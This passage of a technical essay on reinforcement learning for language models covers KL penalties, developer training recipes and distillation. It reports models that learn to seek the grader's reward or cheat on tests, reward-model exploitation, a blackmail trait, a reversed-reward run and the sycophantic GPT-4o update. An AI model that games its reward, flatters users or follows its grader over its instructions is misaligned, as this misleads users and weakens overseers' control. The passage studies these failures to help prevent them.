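A second set of tests used harmless coding preferences, such as double quotes instead of single ones. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training on average across 14 evaluations, though more in some than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the rise happened simply because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

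However, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The promise test also compares only two checkpoints of one model, and because they lacked safety training, the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

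Training on reward hacking had a similar effect in gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

Selection may explain the rise. A habit such as adding a particular check helps on some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can help on nearly all of them. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking still dominates from a lower starting probability if training also becomes diverse enough. The boundary between dominating and not dominating is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The selection equation suggests this is because a general habit rewarded in all N environments receives N times as much reinforcement as a specialised habit rewarded in only one, which can make up for a starting rate N times lower. This is a hypothesis about o3, since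 nobody has measured both quantities in that run.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), an ARENA course participant writing as vigji repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The increase in reward-seeking did not replicate. This is evidence against the idea that training with a verifier always makes a model seek reward, but it doesn't refute the finding for o3. The two models differ in their starting models and training tasks, and probably in the amount of reinforcement learning, and the result doesn't show which difference matters. vigji published the code and fine-tuned models, so others can check whether the test was sensitive enough.

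### Auditing a model before reinforcement learning

Geodesic argues for paying attention to what it calls the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", meaning the alignment-relevant properties that a model has gained by the time heavy reinforcement learning begins. An audit at this point can catch problems while they are still small. Auditors need to record how often the model misbehaves and also score examples of each behaviour with the reward that training will use, because a common fault may fade during training and a rare one may become dominant.

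Sampling can easily miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of responses, a set of 768 samples (48 groups of 16) will contain no example of it about 46% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3,000 samples, and estimating its advantage takes many more. For a known kind of reward hacking, it is easier to write examples by hand and run them through the verifier. If they pass, the developer should repair the verifier before training, even if the model has never produced the hack.

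Deleting bad examples from the SFT data may not remove the behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini that had received only SFT: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. They traced the last two largely to the model that wrote the SFT responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these two traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Developers therefore need to retest the model after filtering, and should check the source of the training responses as well as their content.

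An audit of the starting model also can't replace checks during training. The value of g changes when developers revise the reward or add tasks, and behaviours can spread from one kind of task to another. Repeating the same measurements at regular checkpoints would reveal a rise from 1% to 2%, which in the earlier example comes almost 600 updates before the behaviour reaches 60%. Ordinary behaviour tests may miss a change in reward-seeking, but comparing later checkpoints with the starting model on the test with contrasting documents can show whether the model is starting to follow its grader.

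## Developers' reports: recipes in use and runs that went wrong

Most of the experiments so far used models much smaller than those people use every day. Developers' reports cover the large runs, but they seldom include a second run with a different anchor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. DeepSeek described R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025, and again that September in *Nature*. More recent recipes come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and from *GLM-5* (2026), by its competitor Z.ai.

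| Model | Starting policy | Reference policy | β | Used alongside or instead of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT model | The starting policy | 0.02 | Pre-training text |
| R1-Zero | Base model | Latest policy, renewed every 400 steps | 0.001 | – |
| *Kimi K2* | SFT model | None fixed | – | Penalty on distance from the previous policy, selected text |
| *Kimi K2.5* | SFT model | None fixed | – | Squared version of that penalty, token mask |
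| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | SFT model | None | 0 | Mask for software mismatch, later distillation |
| *Kimi K3* | SFT model | None fixed | – | Per-token regularisation, later distillation |

### InstructGPT: scores that the penalty did not protect

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labellers, trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings, and then used PPO. It applied the KL penalty at each token, with the SFT model as the reference. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons.

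Despite the penalty, scores fell on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a test of translation from French to English. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing in text from GPT-3's pre-training data, which added a term to the objective:

γ E[ log π(x) ], averaged over pre-training texts x

The coefficient γ was 27.8. The resulting model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation, but it scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

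Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger penalty would restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP. They raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but the scores never fully recovered and the reward dropped considerably. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference policy gave similar results.

A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers the policy writes to the training prompts. If those prompts rarely ask for translation, the penalty hardly changes when the model gets worse at translation. The pre-training term, by contrast, penalizes the model for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, whether or not such text comes up during reinforcement learning. Apart from a constant, the term equals −γ KL(P || π), where P is the distribution of pre-training text. Sullivan and Koller use the same divergence to define language drift, but with ideal human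 language in place of pre-training text.

Moonshot AI used the same technique three years later for *Kimi K2*. The team added a loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples so that the model would not forget them or overfit to the reinforcement learning tasks. They reported that this loss substantially improved generalisation across subjects.

### DeepSeek-R1: a reference that moved

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from its base model DeepSeek-V3, using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and the requested format. The *Nature* version of the paper, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), reports that average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the January version puts the final accuracy at 71.0%. A majority vote over many sampled answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

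The run lasted 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The team did this because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and they wanted to balance stability against room to explore. The schedule divides the run into 26 stages. If each stage reached its optimum, the result would be equivalent to a single stage with a β of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. The penalty may have steadied individual updates, but it can hardly have limited how far the policy moved overall.

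The January version gave neither β nor the renewal schedule, so for eight months groups that wanted to reproduce R1-Zero had to guess them.

The penalty did not stop R1-Zero from often mixing Chinese and English in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the reasoning became steadily more mixed when the model was trained without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Readable reasoning is worth that small loss, although the test used a much smaller model than R1.

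R1's final stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek found it necessary to keep this training short even though it had a KL penalty available.

### Recipes without a fixed reference

The *GLM-5* team started from an earlier method that included a KL term and removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement", but they don't report a measurement of the speedup. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, gives slightly more detail. The team found that the policy moved far from the reference despite the KL penalty, and that running the reference model was not worth the computation.

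GLM-5's loss still contains a β, set to 2, which limits the mismatch between the sampling and training software and is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. For each token, the trainer divides the probability from the training software by the probability from the sampling software. If this ratio is below 1/2 or above 2, the token does not contribute to the update. Because both probabilities are computed with the same weights, this mask doesn't restrict how far the policy moves over the run.

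Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. That is right about a fixed reference, but Moonshot AI does penalize movement away from the policy that wrote the current batch. For each response, Kimi K2's training minimises:

( r − r̄ − τ log(π/π_old) )²

Here r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, π_old is the previous policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is zero when log(π/π_old) equals (r − r̄)/τ. This is the formula for the optimal policy π*, with π_old replacing the reference and the average reward replacing the normalising constant.

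In effect, the developer resets the reference at every batch, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. Suppose τ is 10 and a response earns a reward of 1 when the average is 0.25. Its target probability is then its previous probability multiplied by exp(0.075), or about 1.08. If the average stayed the same, 100 such batches would multiply the probability by about 1,800.

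For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI replaced this loss with a policy gradient and a penalty of τ times the squared log ratio at each token. The squared log ratio, measured from the previous policy, is twice the k2 estimator, so it has the correct token-level gradient for fresh samples. Moonshot AI also masks out the reward for any token whose log ratio has left a set interval. PPO would still let the reward push such a token back towards its old probability, but here only the squared penalty can do so. *Kimi K2.5* calls the mask essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls.

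Some developers have kept the KL penalty. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek multiplies the k3 estimator by the importance weight, the correction that Liu's and Zhang's teams recommend for GRPO. DeepSeek also varies the strength of the penalty by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. This agrees with the comparison runs, in which a penalty helped less when a verifier supplied the reward.

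Default settings are a poor guide to what developers use. Lambert gives a fixed β of 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, but the OLMo-2 run he shows from the same code used β = 0, as did the final TMax recipe.

### Teachers in place of a reference

By 2026, many developers were training several specialist models and then merging them into one through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). In this method, the student model writes its own responses, and a specialist suited to the task serves as the teacher. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) traces the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among its later users. He also mentions the latest GPT models, but doesn't cite an OpenAI document.

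*GLM-5* uses this kind of distillation as its last stage, because training for one objective after another had worn away skills learned earlier. The final checkpoints of the earlier stages become the teachers. The usual advantage in the loss gives way to:

log( π_teacher / π )

If the teacher gives a sampled token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69 and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes it less probable. Averaged over the student's own samples, the advantage is −KL(π || π_teacher), so Z.ai, which had removed the KL penalty from its reasoning stage, brought KL back at the end without a reward term.

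Moonshot AI distilled nine teacher models into Kimi K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an account of the company's technical report. The teachers cover three areas (general, agentic and coding tasks) at three levels of reasoning effort. For each token the student generates, the reward is the log ratio of the probability assigned by the teacher for that task and effort level to the student's own probability. The ratio is clipped to keep one token with an extreme value from dominating an update.

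Reflection AI made Beam by merging two experts, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that the trainer computes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of estimating it from the sampled token. This removes one source of noise and took about as long as the estimate in Reflection AI's system. But the gradient treats the preceding text as fixed, so it leaves out each token's effect on later ones. Tang and Munos criticise token-by-token penalties for the same omission.

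Before distillation, the Beam student went through SFT on both experts' data and on responses the experts had generated. MOPD then closed most of the performance gap that remained after SFT.

A teacher constrains a model much more strictly than a reference policy does. Distillation has no reward that favors departing from the teacher, so the best possible student copies its teacher exactly, including any reward hacking the teacher has learned. The quality of the rewards used to train the specialist teachers therefore matters more, because distillation has no separate signal to correct flaws in those rewards.

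If two teachers each supervise half of the responses to a prompt, the optimal student is the geometric mean of the two, as with multiple reference policies. This can be a problem for safety. If the alignment teacher refuses a harmful request half the time and the agentic teacher refuses it once in 10,000 attempts, then, treating refusal as a single choice, the student would refuse only about 1% of the time. An ordinary average would give 25%. Reflection AI avoids this problem by having the alignment teacher supervise every response in safety tasks, but it does mix the teachers for instruction following, long documents and some tool use.

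### More training, and more room to move

Reinforcement learning used to be a small addition to pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that it took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, or about 1.6%. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares three later models by the time their processors were in use:

| Model | Pre-training (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
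|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 times |

The last row is an estimate, because Thinking Machines Lab published how long Inkling's pre-training took but not how many processors it used. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

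These ratios overstate how much more the models change. Reinforcement learning's share of calculations is smaller than its share of GPU-hours because it spends much of its time generating responses, which uses the processors less fully. Much of the growth also comes from longer tasks. The median Beam response took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took over an hour. Models that grade responses or monitor reasoning also use computation without adding updates.

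Longer training can move a policy further when no fixed reference limits the total distance, and habits that were too rare to notice at the start have more time to spread.

Beam's diagnostics allow a rough estimate of how far the policy drifts from the SFT model. Just after a restart, when the sampler and the trainer had the same weights, the KL divergence between them was 0.000087 nats per token. During normal training, with samples about five updates old, the median was 0.00022, so five updates added about 0.00013 nats. If successive shifts were unrelated, they would add up to about 0.027 nats per token over 1,000 updates, or roughly 270 nats for a response of 10,000 tokens. If the shifts all pointed the same way, the total would be far larger. The extrapolation is rough, but it shows that a tiny, steady divergence from the sampler is compatible with a very large one from the SFT model.

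Reflection AI describes its agentic training as "GRPO-style" and does not mention a reference penalty there. The original GRPO includes this penalty but many variants omit it, so readers can't tell whether Reflection AI used one.

### What developers leave out

A recipe shows that a combination of choices produced a working model, but it seldom shows which choices mattered. Between K2 and K2.5, Moonshot AI changed the loss, added a mask and introduced training on images, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of any one change. Exceptions are OpenAI's test of larger β values for InstructGPT and DeepSeek's test of the language reward, which used a small model. At the largest scale, repeating the full run to measure the effect of a penalty would double the cost.

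Developers also mostly publish their final recipe and mention abandoned runs in a sentence or not at all. If ten teams removed the penalty and three of their runs collapsed, readers would probably see only the seven successful recipes. The number of developers who have dropped the penalty is therefore good evidence that large runs can succeed without it, but a poor guide to how often such runs fail.

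Developers' accounts of failed runs are useful because they usually identify a cause. The GLM-5 team traced one failure to the model's attention mechanism, which selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. Fast versions of the selection program could return slightly different results on identical input, so the trainer and the sampler sometimes used different tokens. Performance collapsed after a few steps of reinforcement learning, and the model's outputs became much less varied. The team fixed the problem, which a KL penalty would not have done, by using a slower program that always made the same selection on the same input.

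The first version of Beam's recipe for helpfulness training failed in a more familiar way. Scores in Reflection AI's in-house comparison peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The second version used stronger judges and better answers to compare against, but scores levelled off early. In the third version, after the team had fixed the remaining reward hacks, scores rose throughout training.

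Reflection AI's main defence was to collect new human ratings every two weeks. Annotators rated new responses to between 200 and 300 prompts, and the team used the ratings to recalibrate its automated judges. The annotators' priorities changed as the model did. In early checkpoints they gave most weight to whether a response covered everything the user had asked, while later they cared more about whether it stayed on topic. A reward model trained once at the start would have kept rewarding coverage. The final in-house comparison predicted that people would prefer Beam to the open model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of cases, and human raters did so in 56.3%. Collecting new ratings during training resembles the staged retraining that Gao and colleagues proposed but did not test, though Reflection AI changed too many other things between versions to show how much the new ratings helped.

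### The reversed reward

Ziegler and colleagues describe a 2019 accident in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that labellers would like least. The reward included the KL penalty, so this reversal alone would also have rewarded the model for moving away from normal English, and would ordinarily have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals cancelled. The penalty still kept the model close to normal English, but it did not stop the model from learning to write what labellers disliked.

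The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The team was asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any labeller stop the training could have prevented this.

The formula for π* predicts this outcome. With the reward reversed, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(−r/β), which favours text that is both natural and badly rated. In the earlier mathematics example at β = 0.5, reversing the reward raises the probability of the wrong solution from 70% to 94.5%. The resulting policy is 0.19 nats from the reference, compared with 0.45 nats for the policy trained on the correct reward, so someone monitoring only KL divergence would have judged the harmful run safer.

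### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later and published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

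In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. In its second, more detailed account, it explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

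OpenAI released the model after offline evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial shared a weakness with the reward, since people who enjoy agreement may approve of a sycophantic model for the same reason that they click thumbs-up.

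OpenAI has not published the reference policy, β or divergence for this update, so we can't tell whether a KL penalty failed or whether there was one. A typical penalty would probably have done little to prevent flattery, because ordinary human writing, and therefore the reference policy's output, already contains plenty of it. Suppose the reference policy flatters the user in 5% of its responses and training raises this to 50%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.83 nats. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.017, which even a slight preference for flattery among users could outweigh. OpenAI's remedies were mostly outside the training objective. It planned to add sycophancy evaluations and to let problems with a model's personality block a release.
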